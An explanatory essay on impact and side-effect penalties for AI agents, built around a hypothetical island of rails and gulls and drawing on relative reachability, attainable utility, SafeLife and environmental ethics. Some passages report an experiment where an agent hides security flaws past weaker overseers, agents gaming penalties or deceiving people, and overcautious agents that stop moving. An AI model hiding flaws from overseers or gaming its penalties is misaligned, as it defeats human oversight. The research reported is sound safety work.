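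Many small penalties can add up to more than a large one. If a project permanently lowers the chance of survival of 50,000 species by 0.0001 each, the penalties add up to 5, the same as for five certain extinctions. That may be right if the estimates are accurate, but small errors in the agent's model could produce an equally large total. *RLNVR* (2025) reports a related failure in a language model with several penalties for repetitive or empty output. Together they outweighed the reward, and the model learned that echoing familiar text was safest. Cutting the penalties by 60–75% restored the balance. The paper recommends keeping the combined penalties below half the usual reward, but a penalty for extinction has to exceed the reward to deter the agent.

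### Combining several levels

A penalty based only on which species survive does not change when half the gulls are culled. A post on relative reachability from the Future of Life Institute (2018) acknowledges that people may care about some effects that don't reduce future options. It suggests combining the measure with other considerations, although this might bring back the incentive to offset.

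For the island, designers could use three scores. E is 100 times the added probability that a species dies out, N is 10 times the sum of each species' lasting proportional decline, and I is 0.01 per animal killed. Suppose an agent has to lay a cable across the island and can choose among three routes that earn the same reward. The first runs along the edge of the marsh and harms no animal directly, but raises the rails' chance of extinction by two percentage points. The second crosses the gull colony, killing 150 gulls and permanently reducing their number by 15%. The third runs through a wood and kills 250 beetles, whose numbers soon recover.

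| Route | E | N | I | Sum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marsh edge | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Gull colony | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Wood | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

An agent that minimises the sum takes the marsh edge, and one that minimises the maximum crosses the gull colony. Under a *strict priority order*, or lexicographic order, the agent compares routes on E first, then uses N to break ties, and then I. It rules out the marsh edge because of E and the gull colony because of N, so it goes through the wood.

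Each rule has a typical fault. With the sum, the agent accepts a risk of extinction to save 250 beetles, and the dead gulls are counted under both N and I. The maximum depends only on the largest score, so an agent on the marsh route could kill 200 beetles along the way without increasing its penalty. With the priority order, the agent would choose the wood even if the risk to the rails were one in a billion and every beetle on the route died, provided the beetle population recovered.

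One possible basis for the exchange rate between deaths and risks is what agents already do. *HarvestBench* (2026) tests whether agents built on language models will use extra fuel to avoid killing animals when their instructions don't mention the harm. This measures an agent's willingness to use fuel to spare animals, but it can't show how much fuel the agent ought to use.

### Limits and priorities

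*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) compares a strict priority order with a weighted penalty and a hard limit. In its example, an agent has to reach a target, and the shortest path crosses an unsafe region. With the priority order, the agent goes around the region, while with the penalty it cuts through part of it to save distance. With a hard limit, it may take either path, depending on how much risk the limit allows. On the island, a limit of one percentage point of extinction risk rules out the marsh edge, and the sum then favours the wood, whereas a limit of five points doesn't change the result.

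No weighted sum can reproduce a strict priority order in general, because the smallest increase in the top risk has to outweigh any gain elsewhere. A sum can come close on a small island, where N and I together can't exceed about 140 points. If certain extinction scored just over 14,000, one percentage point of risk would outweigh everything else. Shakerinava and colleagues likewise note that a single reward may be enough for a known, fixed environment. They also show that, under standard assumptions, a priority order always allows a single policy that is best from every starting state and never has to choose actions at random, whereas with hard limits the best policy may depend on where the agent starts or require random choices.

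But a strict order could stop the agent from doing anything. Every step on the island might carry a one-in-a-billion chance of spreading a disease that kills the rails. If standing still carries no such risk, the agent never moves. Designers also have to decide where to put the task in the order. If it comes below all the penalties, the agent avoids even tiny harms instead of doing its job. If it comes just below extinction, the agent will kill any number of gulls to do the job slightly better. Shakerinava and colleagues say priority orders suit only goals that people would never trade against each other, which may be uncommon in practice.

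Ignoring small differences in risk would let the agent act again, but small risks add up. If each action is allowed up to a 0.1% chance of wiping out the rails, a thousand actions at that limit give them a 63% chance of extinction. The limit therefore has to cover the whole plan, or the combined actions of all the agents if several share the island.

Researchers have implemented priority orders as learning algorithms. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presents several, proves that they converge and compares them with methods that use hard limits. In *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, Tercan and Prabhu (2024) found that earlier methods had practical faults, including agents that never reached their goal, and proposed fixes. The method in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) instead adjusts the strength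 of a penalty while the agent is running and guarantees a limit on how often the agent will break a rule. That guarantee is useful for mistakes that are tolerable occasionally, but the extinction of the rails would be permanent. Nobody seems to have published a system that combines extinction risk, population sizes and individual deaths in any of these ways.

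## Attainable utility and learned descriptions

Alexander Turner, who introduced attainable utility, thinks an event has an impact if it changes how well somebody can achieve their goals. He argues that it is wrong to start from a description of the world, which penalties based on extinction risk, population sizes or individual deaths all do.

### Impact on someone

Turner (2019) writes in *Deducing Impact* that "impact is in the eye of the beholder." A traffic jam matters a great deal to commuters who are late and hardly at all to anyone else. He also imagines the ocean submerging a forest, so that deer can no longer survive there but fish gain new habitat. Likewise, draining the island's marsh would be a disaster for the rails and anyone who came to see them, but a farmer would gain a field.

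Turner argues that the size of a physical change is a poor guide to its impact. Rearranging stars that nobody can ever reach would be an enormous change but wouldn't matter to anyone, while small changes can matter a lot. Writing as TurnTrout (2019), he recalls in *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* that he used to connect impact with changes in what objects are, as when a vase becomes a red vase. In three minutes he listed many counterexamples, including losing one's keys and being locked in a room.

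This account still needs some description of the world. Turner (TurnTrout) accepts that treating everything as a single state would be ridiculous, but says any description will do if it can represent what someone cares about. A list of species is enough for a person who cares only about extinctions, but not for one who cares about each gull. Turner has also proved that, in a deterministic world with finitely many states, the best attainable scores for all possible reward functions contain the same information as a map of which states lead to which. A measure based on goals therefore requires choosing which goals to include instead of which states to distinguish.

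Readers of the post disagreed about how much an AI would need to know. One, riceissa, thought it would need a detailed understanding of human values and concepts to work out its impact on people, whereas physical change seems easier to calculate. Matthew Barnett replied that a slightly wrong goal might be catastrophic for an AI to maximise but fairly harmless in a set of goals to preserve. That is plausible for small errors, since a set that includes "have 37 rails" instead of "have rails" still gives the rails some protection. The rails get no protection if the set includes nothing about them.

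Ricardo Meneghin argued that any useful agent's internal picture of the world will already give weight to what matters and none to the air the agent displaces. For example, if people could get in the way of its plans, its picture will include people. However, an agent can drain a marsh without knowing what a rail is, because the rails don't get in its way.

Another commenter, johnswentworth, pointed out that people can have goals about things that don't exist, such as keeping ghosts happy. An AI that preserves how well people *expect* to do can succeed by deceiving them. Rails are easy to fake because they hide in the reeds, so a loudspeaker playing their calls might satisfy birdwatchers for years after the last rail had died. TurnTrout agreed that the formulas weren't good enough to use as an explicit objective. He said his theory explains why people find things impactful, and that what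 to build is a separate question.

### Whose abilities the penalty tracks

The penalty from Turner and his co-authors tracks the agent's own abilities, not those of people or deer. Daniel Filan questioned this when he interviewed Turner for AXRP. If a robot breaks a vase, Filan said, the problem seems to be that its owner can no longer use the vase, rather than that the robot can't. Turner answered that a robot's possible actions are known, while a person's are hard to measure. He added that there is a limit to how much people can lose if they can still correct the robot and the robot can still do the right thing. But he acknowledged that a robot's abilities don't always match a person's.

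The penalty protects a species only as far as the agent's auxiliary goals depend on it, which may be not at all. Suppose the auxiliary goals are to deliver a parcel to each of ten places on the island. Killing every beetle and every rail then carries no penalty, because the agent can deliver parcels just as well without them. Draining the marsh does carry a penalty, because it shortens some of the routes, but the penalty would be the same if no rails lived there. An eleventh goal, worth 1 if rails are alive and 0 otherwise, would add 1/11 to the penalty for wiping them out. The beetles would need a goal of their own, unless another goal depended on them, such as harvesting a fruit they pollinate.

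Turner's first experiments used random goals, which can cover everything in the description but give an odd result for extinctions. In the example of the ten islands, each with its own species of rail, a species list has 1,024 states. Each auxiliary goal gives every state a random reward between 0 and 1, and the agent could quickly move to any state it can still reach and stay there. With n reachable states, the best available reward averages n/(n + 1), and each extinction halves n. The table gives the drop in the average attainable reward per step, next to the relative reachability penalty under the stepwise baseline.

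| Extinction | Random goals | Relative reachability |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.001 | 0.5 |
| Fifth | 0.015 | 0.031 |
| Tenth | 0.167 | 0.001 |

With random goals, the penalty for each loss rises as species disappear. When there are 1,024 states to choose from, losing half of them barely lowers the best available reward, because another state is nearly always almost as good. The penalty therefore protects the last species well but not the first few. If the agent earns 1 for each marsh it drains and the penalty weight is 20, it drains six marshes and leaves four. This happens because random goals have a built-in assumption that a world without one of the rails is as likely to be the best world as any other.

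Filan also asked whether the random auxiliary goals need the right kind of variables, such as temperature instead of the positions of air molecules. Turner suggested giving them the same format as the agent's main reward, which would usually describe objects and features instead of the whole state. That may work for a household robot whose reward refers to furniture. But if an agent's reward depends on the water level in a marsh, goals in the same format would also be about water levels and would again leave out the rails.

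In the same interview, Turner said he had become less hopeful about using such penalties to make very powerful AI safe. Even if designers could reliably limit an AI's impact, he expected competing companies to set the limit too high. He thought the main danger from very powerful AI was that it would take power from people, not that it would cause side effects such as broken vases. He suggested penalising an agent for large increases in its ability to achieve its own main goal. This penalty could let the agent drain the marsh, since exterminating a rail gives it very little power.

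### A grid of living cells

The experiments that most resemble an ecosystem use SafeLife, the test suite by Wainwright and Eckersley. Its living cells follow the rules of Conway's Game of Life. Each square on the grid has eight neighbours. A dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes to life, a living cell with fewer than two or more than three living neighbours dies, and every other cell stays the same. A square block of four living cells therefore lasts indefinitely, because each has three living neighbours. Three living cells in a row form a *blinker*, which flips between horizontal and vertical at every step.

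SafeLife adds colours and an agent that can create or remove single cells. The agent earns rewards for building patterns in marked places or for removing red cells. Green patterns are often in the way but don't affect the reward. In some levels, *spawners* keep producing new yellow cells at random. Many green patterns are fragile, while yellow ones soon grow back if disturbed.

To score side effects, Wainwright and Eckersley let the level run once with the agent and once without it. After the agent has finished, both versions continue for another 1,000 steps with no interference. For each type of cell α and each square x, they calculate the share of those steps in which the square holds that type:

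$$\rho_\alpha(x)=\frac{1}{1000}\sum_{t=1}^{1000}\mathbf{1}[s_t(x)=\alpha]$$

Each type has two density maps, one with the agent and one without, and its score is the earth mover's distance between them. Extra yellow cells can't make up for missing green ones, because each type is scored separately.

In ecological terms, this describes a state by its population sizes, with a separate count for each species in each place, averaged over time. It ignores which individual cells are alive. Introducing ducks would not offset the loss of the rails, provided the two species had different colours.

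But a colour may cover several kinds of pattern. Suppose a disturbance turns the last green blinker into a green block in the same place. Most of the density stays where it was or moves two squares, so the score is only 1.38, whereas erasing the blinker would score 3. The extinction of blinkers would therefore score lower if blocks replaced them. Removing the last green cell also adds no more to the score than removing any other. If a damaged pattern survives for 900 of the 1,000 steps before dying out, the score includes only a tenth of the loss, and even less if the pattern dies later.

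Random growth makes the score less precise. Even without an agent, two runs of a level with spawners differ by about 10% of the average number of randomly growing cells. Minor harm to a fluctuating population would be hard to distinguish from this noise.

Wainwright and Eckersley also trained agents with a simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting value. In levels with spawners where the task was to remove red cells, a moderate penalty raised damage to yellow patterns from 9% to 91% of the maximum, because the agents destroyed new growth to keep the grid unchanged. Damage to green patterns fell only from 28% to 23%. The agents' behavior was like shooting young gulls to keep an island's gull population at its starting size.

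### One auxiliary goal learned from pictures

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested attainable utility on four SafeLife tasks. The game has billions of states, so an agent would need far too much experience to learn how well it could do on a reward that gives each state a random value. They instead used a neural network to generate a single auxiliary reward.

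The agent first acts at random for 100,000 steps while a program collects images of the game. The program shrinks the images, converts them to grayscale, and uses them to train a *variational autoencoder*, in which an encoder compresses each image into a few numbers and a decoder reconstructs the image approximately from those numbers. In the main experiments the encoder produces a single number, which serves as the auxiliary reward. Over the next million steps, a second network learns how much of this reward the agent could collect after each possible action. The agent then trains on its task for 3.9 million steps, with a penalty whenever an action changes the amount it could collect, compared with doing nothing.

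The table compares the results with the same learning algorithm without a penalty. Side effects are changes to green cells.

| Task | Side effects | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns near spawners | 39% | 111% |

A simple penalty for changing cells from their starting values did about as well as the learned penalty on side effects in the first task, and better in the second and third. But the agent earned less reward with the simple penalty in all four tasks, and usually earned none near spawners. With the learned penalty, the agent could still do its job, which helped most in a level that kept changing on its own.

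Turner and colleagues were surprised that a single goal worked so well. They suspect that destroying patterns makes many different goals harder to achieve, so almost any goal could be used to detect the damage. In support of this, replacing the encoder's number with a random weighted sum of pixels cut side effects by 48% near spawners, though only slightly in the other tasks. Using four or eight goals worked poorly, even though more goals had helped in the earlier, smaller grids. Raising the maximum penalty weight from 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at higher weights it stopped moving.

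These are early results. Turner and colleagues tested the agents on the levels they had trained on, usually eight at a time, and performance varied between sets of levels. None of the tasks tested whether the agent would spare the last pattern of its kind. The score measured how much green was left, and green cells were common and easy to see.

### What an encoder leaves out

A learned encoder is also a state abstraction, since it puts all images that it maps to the same number in the same cell. These cells result from training rather than from anyone's direct choice. Training favours features that help the decoder rebuild the image, mostly ones that cover many pixels and change often.

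Suppose a camera above the marsh takes pictures of 10,000 pixels. The marsh is flooded half the time, and flooding turns 3,000 pixels from light to dark. A rail shows up as one dark pixel in one picture out of 100. Without information about the water, the decoder's best guess for each of the 3,000 pixels is halfway between light and dark, which gives a squared error of 0.25 per pixel, or 750 per picture. Without information about the rail, the average squared error is about 0.01 per picture. If the encoder can use only one number, describing the water reduces the error about 75,000 times as much as describing the rail.

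In principle, one number could record the water in its first digits and the rail in later ones. But a variational autoencoder adds random noise to the number during training, which wipes out such fine differences. Shrinking the images loses more detail. If each new pixel averages a 10-by-10 square, a black rail that filled one pixel on a white background darkens the new pixel by only 1%. In SafeLife, keeping only brightness also makes green and yellow cells look the same unless they differ in brightness.

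A rare animal may not appear in the training images. If a rail appears in one image out of 100,000 on average, and the images are independent, the chance that 100,000 images contain no rail is about 37%. Consecutive images usually show much the same scene, so the real chance would be higher.

An attainable utility penalty based on this encoder would heavily penalize draining the marsh, because the agent could no longer control the water. The penalty would be just as large if the marsh had no rails. Shooting all the rails without touching the water would incur almost no penalty. A longer code could hold more information about rails, but in SafeLife, codes with more numbers made the auxiliary reward harder to learn, and side effects usually increased.

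### Overseers and calibrated penalties

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, published in May 2026, removes the need to measure what an agent could achieve. Any program that gives an action a score can act as an *overseer*, whether it is a language model, a safety rule or a population model. If q_i(s,a) is overseer i's score for action a in state s, and a₀ is a cautious baseline action, the penalty is

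$$\Delta(s,a)=\sum_i\big|q_i(s,a)-q_i(s,a_0)\big|$$

The agent chooses the action with the highest value of U − λΔ, where U is its own rating of the action. After each action, a controller adjusts λ:

$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\eta(\ell_t-\alpha)$$

Here ℓ is the observed harm on a scale from 0 to 1, α is the average harm the designers will tolerate, and η sets the size of the adjustment. So λ rises after serious harm and falls after safe actions.

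The method worked well in a test with 300 real software problems. An agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 offered three fixes for each problem. In half the cases, it had secret instructions to hide a security flaw in the most thorough fix. Ten overseers built on a weaker model rated the fixes, each seeing only the fix and four randomly chosen files. With a target of 5%, the system accepted a flawed fix in 5.0% of cases, compared with 55% without the penalty. The penalty also reduced the share of problems solved from 29% to 14.3%.

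On the island, one overseer could estimate the rails' chance of survival and another could map the wetland, so the method wouldn't depend on an encoder representing the birds. But someone has to think of each overseer. The proof that the method can control harm assumes that every action except the baseline changes at least one overseer's score. If draining the marsh changed none of them, Δ would be zero and no value of λ would stop the agent from draining it.

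The controller also handles extinctions badly. Suppose α is 0.01 and η is 0.1. Each safe action lowers λ by 0.001, so the agent becomes less cautious the longer it goes without harming anything. If it then wipes out the rails, λ rises by 0.099, and 99 safe actions bring it back to where it was. Over 1,000 actions, a 1% limit would allow ten extinctions, one for each species of rail in the example of ten islands. The paper notes that the method is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

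Delays weaken the guarantee further. If news of some harm arrives up to D steps late, the limit on average harm after t steps rises by D/(t + 1). For the trees that die out a century after the rails, D is 36,500 if each step is a day. Ten years after the agent starts work, this term is about 10, which makes the guarantee useless because average harm can't exceed 1.

### Learning what can be undone

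Other researchers train agents to estimate directly whether an action can be undone. In *Learning to Undo* (Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal, 2025), the agent checks after each action whether it returns to the earlier state within K steps. The estimate Φ moves towards 1 if it does and towards 0 if it doesn't, and the agent receives a penalty proportional to 1 − Φ.

Sorstkins and colleagues tested the method on two small problems. In one, an agent walks along the edge of a cliff. It fell 2.21 times per attempt without any protection and 0.004 times with the full method. But this improvement came from a separate *rollback* feature, which put the agent back in its previous state after a move that looked bad. With the reversibility penalty alone, it fell 2.38 times, slightly more than with no protection. They suggest that the estimate misleads the agent when moves often leave it where it was or send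 it back to the start. An agent can use rollback in a simulation, but not after draining a real marsh.

Counting returns depends on how the island is described, just as reachability does. Every action looks irreversible if the description lists each animal, but shooting 39 of the 40 rails looks harmless if it lists only species. The result also depends on the window K. If K is one year, a gull cull from which the population takes several years to recover looks as permanent as an extinction.

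The estimate may also change too slowly. In one set of experiments, Φ started at 0.8 and moved 1% of the way towards each new result. If the agent drained all ten marshes, and the estimator treated them as the same situation, the estimated chance of undoing the tenth would still be 72%. A lower starting value would be safer for marshes but would also discourage harmless actions that the agent hadn't tried yet.

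An older method by Grinsztajn and colleagues looks at the order of events. If one state nearly always comes after another and never before it, the change is probably irreversible, as with an intact vase and a broken one. Shaik and Venkataraman (2026), in *REVERSAL-BENCH*, point out that this fails once nothing is changing. An object lying out of reach on the floor and an object resting safely on a table both look the same from one moment to the next. Successive years on an island without rails would also look the same in either order, so the method couldn't tell a permanent loss from a stable population.

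Shaik and Venkataraman use a more direct test, which they call a *reset oracle*. It saves the complete state of a simulation, searches for a way back to the starting conditions, and then restores the saved state. If the search finds no way back, the oracle labels the state irreversible, although a better search might have found one. The oracle labelled 28.3% of 44.9 million steps from simulated robot tasks as irreversible.

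A network trained on such labels predicted very accurately when a cube was about to slide off a table. The robot often still couldn't save the cube, because its arm couldn't reach around to stop it. Detectors that used camera images were accurate on the kind of task they had trained on but didn't generalise to very different tasks. By analogy, a detector trained on birds lost to hunting might fail to recognise the danger to a bird that is about to lose its only marsh. Ecologists also have nothing like the oracle, since they can't save an island's state, try to bring back its rails and then return the island to that state.

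### Recognising an extinction never seen before

An agent on the island will not see the rails die out until it is too late. Whether it then expects them to come back depends on how its model generalizes from the population sizes it has seen to those it hasn't.

Suppose the agent has watched the rails for many years while their number varied between 30 and 50. Low years tended to be followed by increases and high years by decreases. Two simple models fit this pattern almost equally well. In one, next year's number is 20 plus half of this year's number, n. In the other, it is

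$$n\,e^{0.5(1-n/40)}$$

so the number of birds grows or shrinks in proportion to how many there are.

| Rails this year | Next year, straight-line model | Next year, proportional model |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 44 |
| 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 30 | 35 | 34 |
| 10 | 25 | 15 |
| 2 | 21 | 3 |
| 0 | 20 | 0 |

Between 30 and 50 rails, the models' predictions never differ by more than about one bird, and normal variation would make it hard to tell which model is right. But the straight-line model predicts that 20 rails will appear on an island that has none, so a reachability penalty based on it would treat extinction as a temporary decline. The proportional model predicts that extinction is permanent, even without any data on extinctions, because in that model new rails come only from existing ones.

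A neural network trained on the same years won't necessarily learn the proportional model. Designers can build in the rule that animals need parents, or add records of other species that died out. The rule covers every species, but it is wrong where birds could arrive from elsewhere, and it doesn't identify what each species needs. An ecologist who knew similar birds would expect no rails the year after the agent drained the marsh, but the proportional model would still predict 40, because every year in its data had a marsh.

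## What different views of animals and species require

Even if the agent's model included the marsh and correctly predicted that draining it would kill every rail, designers would still have to decide whether this is worse than shooting 500 gulls. Philosophers disagree about such questions, and their theories require different descriptions of the world. As with the true reward, a description suits a theory only if it distinguishes every pair of states that the theory values differently.

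### Rights need individuals and their histories

Regan (2004), in *The Case for Animal Rights*, calls an animal a "subject-of-a-life" if it perceives, remembers and wants things, and what happens to it matters to it. He argues that all such animals have an equal right to respectful treatment, and that the combined benefits to others cannot justify harming one. Regan cautiously draws the line at mentally normal mammals at least a year old, but he later argued that birds are also subjects-of-a-life and that fish may be.

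For Regan, the size of a population makes no moral difference, so shooting one of the last rails is no worse than shooting a gull. The blog post *Tom Regan on Endangered Species* (2012) reproduces a passage in which he supports protecting endangered animals because poachers and developers violate the rights of individuals, not because the species is rare. He worries that campaigns for rare species encourage people to think that trapping common animals is acceptable.

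Population sizes, species lists and indices all leave out the differences that matter to Regan. A list of individuals includes them, and his theory shortens that list. If birds count and beetles don't, the island's list falls from 11,040 entries to 1,040. His theory may also remove the problem of changed conceptions. If only animals that exist at some time can have rights, a footstep that changes which chick hatches violates nobody's rights.

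To fit Regan's view, a description would have to record how each animal came to die as well as which animals are alive. Regan accepts that people in an overloaded lifeboat may throw a dog overboard to save themselves, but he rejects experimenting on a dog to save people who have the same disease. The dog dies and the people live in both cases, but he argues that the laboratory has already violated the dog's rights by using it as a resource. Reachability doesn't depend on this history unless the description includes it. A penalty also lets a large enough reward justify killing any number of gulls, which Regan rules out, so a hard limit would be closer to his view.

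### Welfare needs a record of experience

Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* (1975) argues that equal interests deserve equal consideration, whatever the species. Suppose a parasite causes the island's gulls constant pain but doesn't kill them or stop them breeding. A description of which individuals are alive, how large the population is or which species are present would not distinguish this colony from a healthy one.

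A description of welfare does not need to identify individual gulls. If it records only how many of 1,000 gulls are at each of five levels of welfare, there are about 42 billion possible states. Recording each gull's level separately would give 5^1,000 states, a number with 699 digits. Measuring how a gull feels is a harder problem than reducing the number of states.

Even with perfect measurements, reachability would miss a lot of suffering. If an agent keeps the gulls in cramped cages for a month and then releases them unharmed, it hasn't made any state unreachable, so the undiscounted penalty is zero. Attainable utility does little better, even with gull welfare as an auxiliary goal. It measures the best the agent could do from now on, which would be to open the cages at once. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent gets a small penalty for shutting the gulls in and none for keeping them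 in, because leaving them there counts as doing nothing. To account for the suffering, designers would have to add a penalty for every day it lasts.

### Holism needs living communities

The American ecologist Aldo Leopold proposed in 1949 judging an action by whether it helps to protect the "integrity, stability, and beauty" of the natural community. J. Baird Callicott's *Animal Liberation: A Triangular Affair* (1980) contrasts this *land ethic* with the ethics of animal liberation. The land ethic gives moral standing to plants, soils and waters as well as animals, and it allows some hunting. In passages that Dale Jamieson quotes, Callicott ranks lakes and forests above individual animals and suggests that some bacteria may be worth more than dogs. Peped's *Ethical Theories and the Environment* points out that Callicott's version of the land ethic implies sacrificing an individual whenever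 the good of the community requires it. Callicott later repudiated many of the conclusions in his 1980 paper.

Holmes Rolston, another environmental philosopher, called extinction a kind of "superkilling" because it ends a form of life as well as the lives of its members. On this view, a species has value as a continuing line of descent, so a genetically edited lookalike from a de-extinction project would not restore what was lost.

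Suppose an agent moves all 40 rails to a mainland aviary and drains their marsh. The same birds are alive and the species is still on the world list, but its natural community is gone. A description that captures this loss needs to include habitats, whether wild populations can sustain themselves, and relations such as which animals spread which seeds, but it doesn't need to identify each gull.

### Usefulness depends on the use

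People who value species for their present uses may need a much coarser description. If visitors enjoy ducks as much as rails, an island with either is worth the same to the tourist trade. Future uses require more detail, because nobody knows which beetle might yield a drug. This reason for conservation is closest to relative reachability, which also gives weight to options before anyone knows whether they will matter. But frozen tissue might preserve a species' usefulness to a chemist, though not to a birdwatcher.

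### Shooting barred owls

The northern spotted owl lives in old forests in the Pacific Northwest. The barred owl, a larger relative from eastern North America, spread there during the twentieth century and is displacing it. In 2024 the US Fish and Wildlife Service approved a plan to shoot up to about 450,000 barred owls over 30 years. A field experiment that Wiens and colleagues published in 2021 suggests the plan could work. Spotted owl numbers fell by about 12% a year where barred owls remained, but by only 0.2% where researchers removed them. At these rates, 1,000 spotted owls would fall to about 20 in 30 years without removals and to about 940 with them.

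Suppose the full cull saves the northern spotted owl from extinction, and 10,000 more spotted owls live during those years than would have without it. The barred owl survives as a species in either case. The table gives the penalty for the cull, compared with a future in which nobody acts. The first row adds 1 for each owl killed or saved, and the other rows use undiscounted relative reachability.

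| Description | Only losses count | Gains count too |
|---|---|---|
| Individual owls | 450,000 | 460,000 |
| Species present | 0 | 0 |
| Subspecies present | 0 | 1/2 |

With a list of individuals and a substantial penalty weight, the agent won't shoot, but with a list of species it will if that increases its task reward at all. A species list wouldn't record the northern spotted owl's extinction because the owl, like the northern white rhino, is a subspecies. A subspecies list would record it, but if the measure penalizes gains as well as losses, the agent gets the same penalty for rescuing the owl as for exterminating it.

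Under an inaction baseline, none of these penalties gives the agent a reason to save the owl, because doing nothing always has a penalty of zero. If the baseline is instead the starting state and the description lists subspecies, the penalty favours the cull, because doing nothing has a penalty of 1/2 once the owl has died out and the cull has a penalty of zero.

Under Regan's theory, the cull is wrong because it kills some animals to benefit others. A holist could support it, but would have to decide whether barred owls now belong in the western forests. Someone concerned with welfare would ask how much the shot owls suffer and how the surviving spotted owls and their prey fare, none of which appears in the table.

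### Eradicating the New World screwworm

The New World screwworm is a fly whose larvae eat the living flesh of warm-blooded animals, including livestock, deer and occasionally people. The United States eradicated it in the 1960s by releasing sterile males. CBS News' *What to know about the flesh-eating New World screwworm fly* explains that a female mates only once. If that mate is sterile, she has no young.

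The fly has since returned. It broke through the containment line in the forest between Colombia and Panama in 2023 and spread north, according to KSL's *A billion flies are now in the screwworm fight*. Mexico reported more than 29,000 cases between November 2024 and late June 2026, according to Straight Arrow News' *New sterile fly facility opens as screwworm cases prompt heightened response*. The United States confirmed its first cases in years in June 2026 and had recorded 48 by early September.

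*Deliberate extinction by genome modification* (Kaebnick, Collins and colleagues, 2025) discusses whether people should eradicate the species everywhere. The existing method is probably too expensive for most of South America, but genetic modification could make it much cheaper. In one modified strain, female larvae die unless they get the antibiotic tetracycline, so breeders can raise and release only males. A *gene drive*, which passes a trait to nearly all offspring, might be even more effective but needs further research.

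The case for eradication is that infestations cause great suffering, are hard to treat and threaten food supplies. The case against is the value of the species in itself and any ecological role it has, such as limiting deer numbers. Kaebnick and colleagues find both reasons against eradication limited. Philosophers dispute whether a species has value simply as a species, and the fly's removal from North and Central America had no known major environmental effect. Most of the group found the case for eradication compelling.

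They reached different conclusions about other species. Malaria kills more than half a million people a year, but stopping it requires eliminating only the parasite, not the mosquitoes that carry it. They also rejected using gene drives against invasive rats on islands unless the risk of wiping out rats worldwide was negligible.

Sterile males prevent new flies from being conceived without shortening the life of any living fly. If the description lists only living animals, eradication by this method has no penalty. If it lists species, the penalty is 1/2, the same as for losing the island's rail. This is the reverse of the barred owl cull, which had a huge penalty under a list of individuals and none under a list of species.

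Kaebnick and colleagues define full extinction as eradication everywhere except in holding facilities. The penalty for eradicating every wild screwworm is zero if "present" includes a laboratory colony, since someone could release the captive flies. It is also zero if only wild populations count, as long as the agent could release captive flies itself. The penalty is 1/2 only if nobody keeps any flies or the model rules out releasing them.

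Kaebnick and colleagues also ask whether people's willingness to eradicate the screwworm partly reflects a dislike of parasites. Conservation biologists already remove parasitic insects, such as the condor louse, from the endangered animals they depend on. The louse has its own entry in a species list, so an agent that saved the condor by exterminating the louse would get a penalty of 1/2.

The group holds that species have high but not absolute value. A penalty for extinction that a large enough benefit can outweigh fits this view better than a rule that gives avoiding extinction strict priority. Such a rule would forbid eradicating the screwworm no matter how much suffering the screwworm caused.

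### Whether the penalty protects suffering in nature

Under an inaction baseline, an agent gets no penalty for leaving a deer to die of screwworm, but may get one for eradicating the fly. Someone concerned with welfare could object that the penalty favours nature as it is, however much wild animals suffer. The philosopher Mark Sagoff reads Singer's argument as implying that society should relieve animal suffering wherever it can at a reasonable cost. He doubts that Leopold would have agreed, since natural selection is not obviously humanitarian. The objection therefore matters more to followers of Singer than to those of Leopold.

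One reply is that keeping an option open doesn't mean endorsing the present state. An agent could treat every infested deer, or suppress the fly across a whole continent, with no undiscounted penalty as long as the fly could return. People could still choose extinction later, but they might not be able to reverse it.

This reply works for relief that people can reverse, but a screwworm population that is suppressed rather than eradicated can return and be expensive to contain. The United States recorded 473 cases in 1971 and nearly 100,000 the next year. To contain the current outbreak, the government plans to produce 100 million sterile flies a week by the end of 2026, and a $750 million plant in Texas may produce up to 300 million a week from late 2027, according to KERA News' *Here's what officials are doing to stop the spread* (2026). Kaebnick and colleagues say the fly's return suggests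 that only complete eradication may solve the problem permanently.

Meanwhile, the animals living with the fly suffer much of the harm from keeping the choice open. Suppose that wild screwworms infest 10,000 animals a year, and that there is a 5% chance people will later wish they had kept the species. If losing it would then be as bad as a million infestations, avoiding that risk justifies accepting up to 50,000 infestations. Waiting is therefore worthwhile for at most five years, and only if people will know by then whether they want the species.

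Relative reachability counts the lost option but not the yearly infestations, because those also occur in the baseline. The designers could add animal suffering to the task reward, but only if they thought of it beforehand. A captive colony would preserve the option with much less harm to wild animals. This would work for the screwworm, which people already raise by the million, but not for a rail whose value to holists depends on its place in a marsh.

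### Asking which features may change

Designers could let people decide what the agent may change. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) describes the world by a list of features and divides them into three groups. *Free* features may change, *locked* features may not, and *unknown* features are those the user hasn't mentioned. The agent treats unknown features as locked until the user says otherwise.

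The agent first works out which unknown features its best plan would change under at least one possible set of answers, and it needs to ask only about those. In the paper's example, a robot has to reach a switch and might dirty a carpet, move one of two boxes or open a door. It doesn't need to ask about a third box, because no best plan would involve moving it.

If the agent may ask only one question about a limited number of features, it chooses the one with the smallest *maximum regret*. For a query q, this is

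$$MR(q)=\max_{q',\,C}\big[u(q',C)-u(q,C)\big]$$

where C is the set of features that the user would in fact allow to change, q′ is another possible query, and u is the value of the best plan the agent can safely follow after the answer. Suppose the agent can carry its parcel around the island for a reward of 6, through the gull colony for 10 or across a drained marsh for 11. If it asks about the marsh, the worst case is that only the gull colony was free, which costs it 4. If it asks about the gulls, the worst case is that only the marsh was free, which costs it 5. It therefore asks about the marsh.

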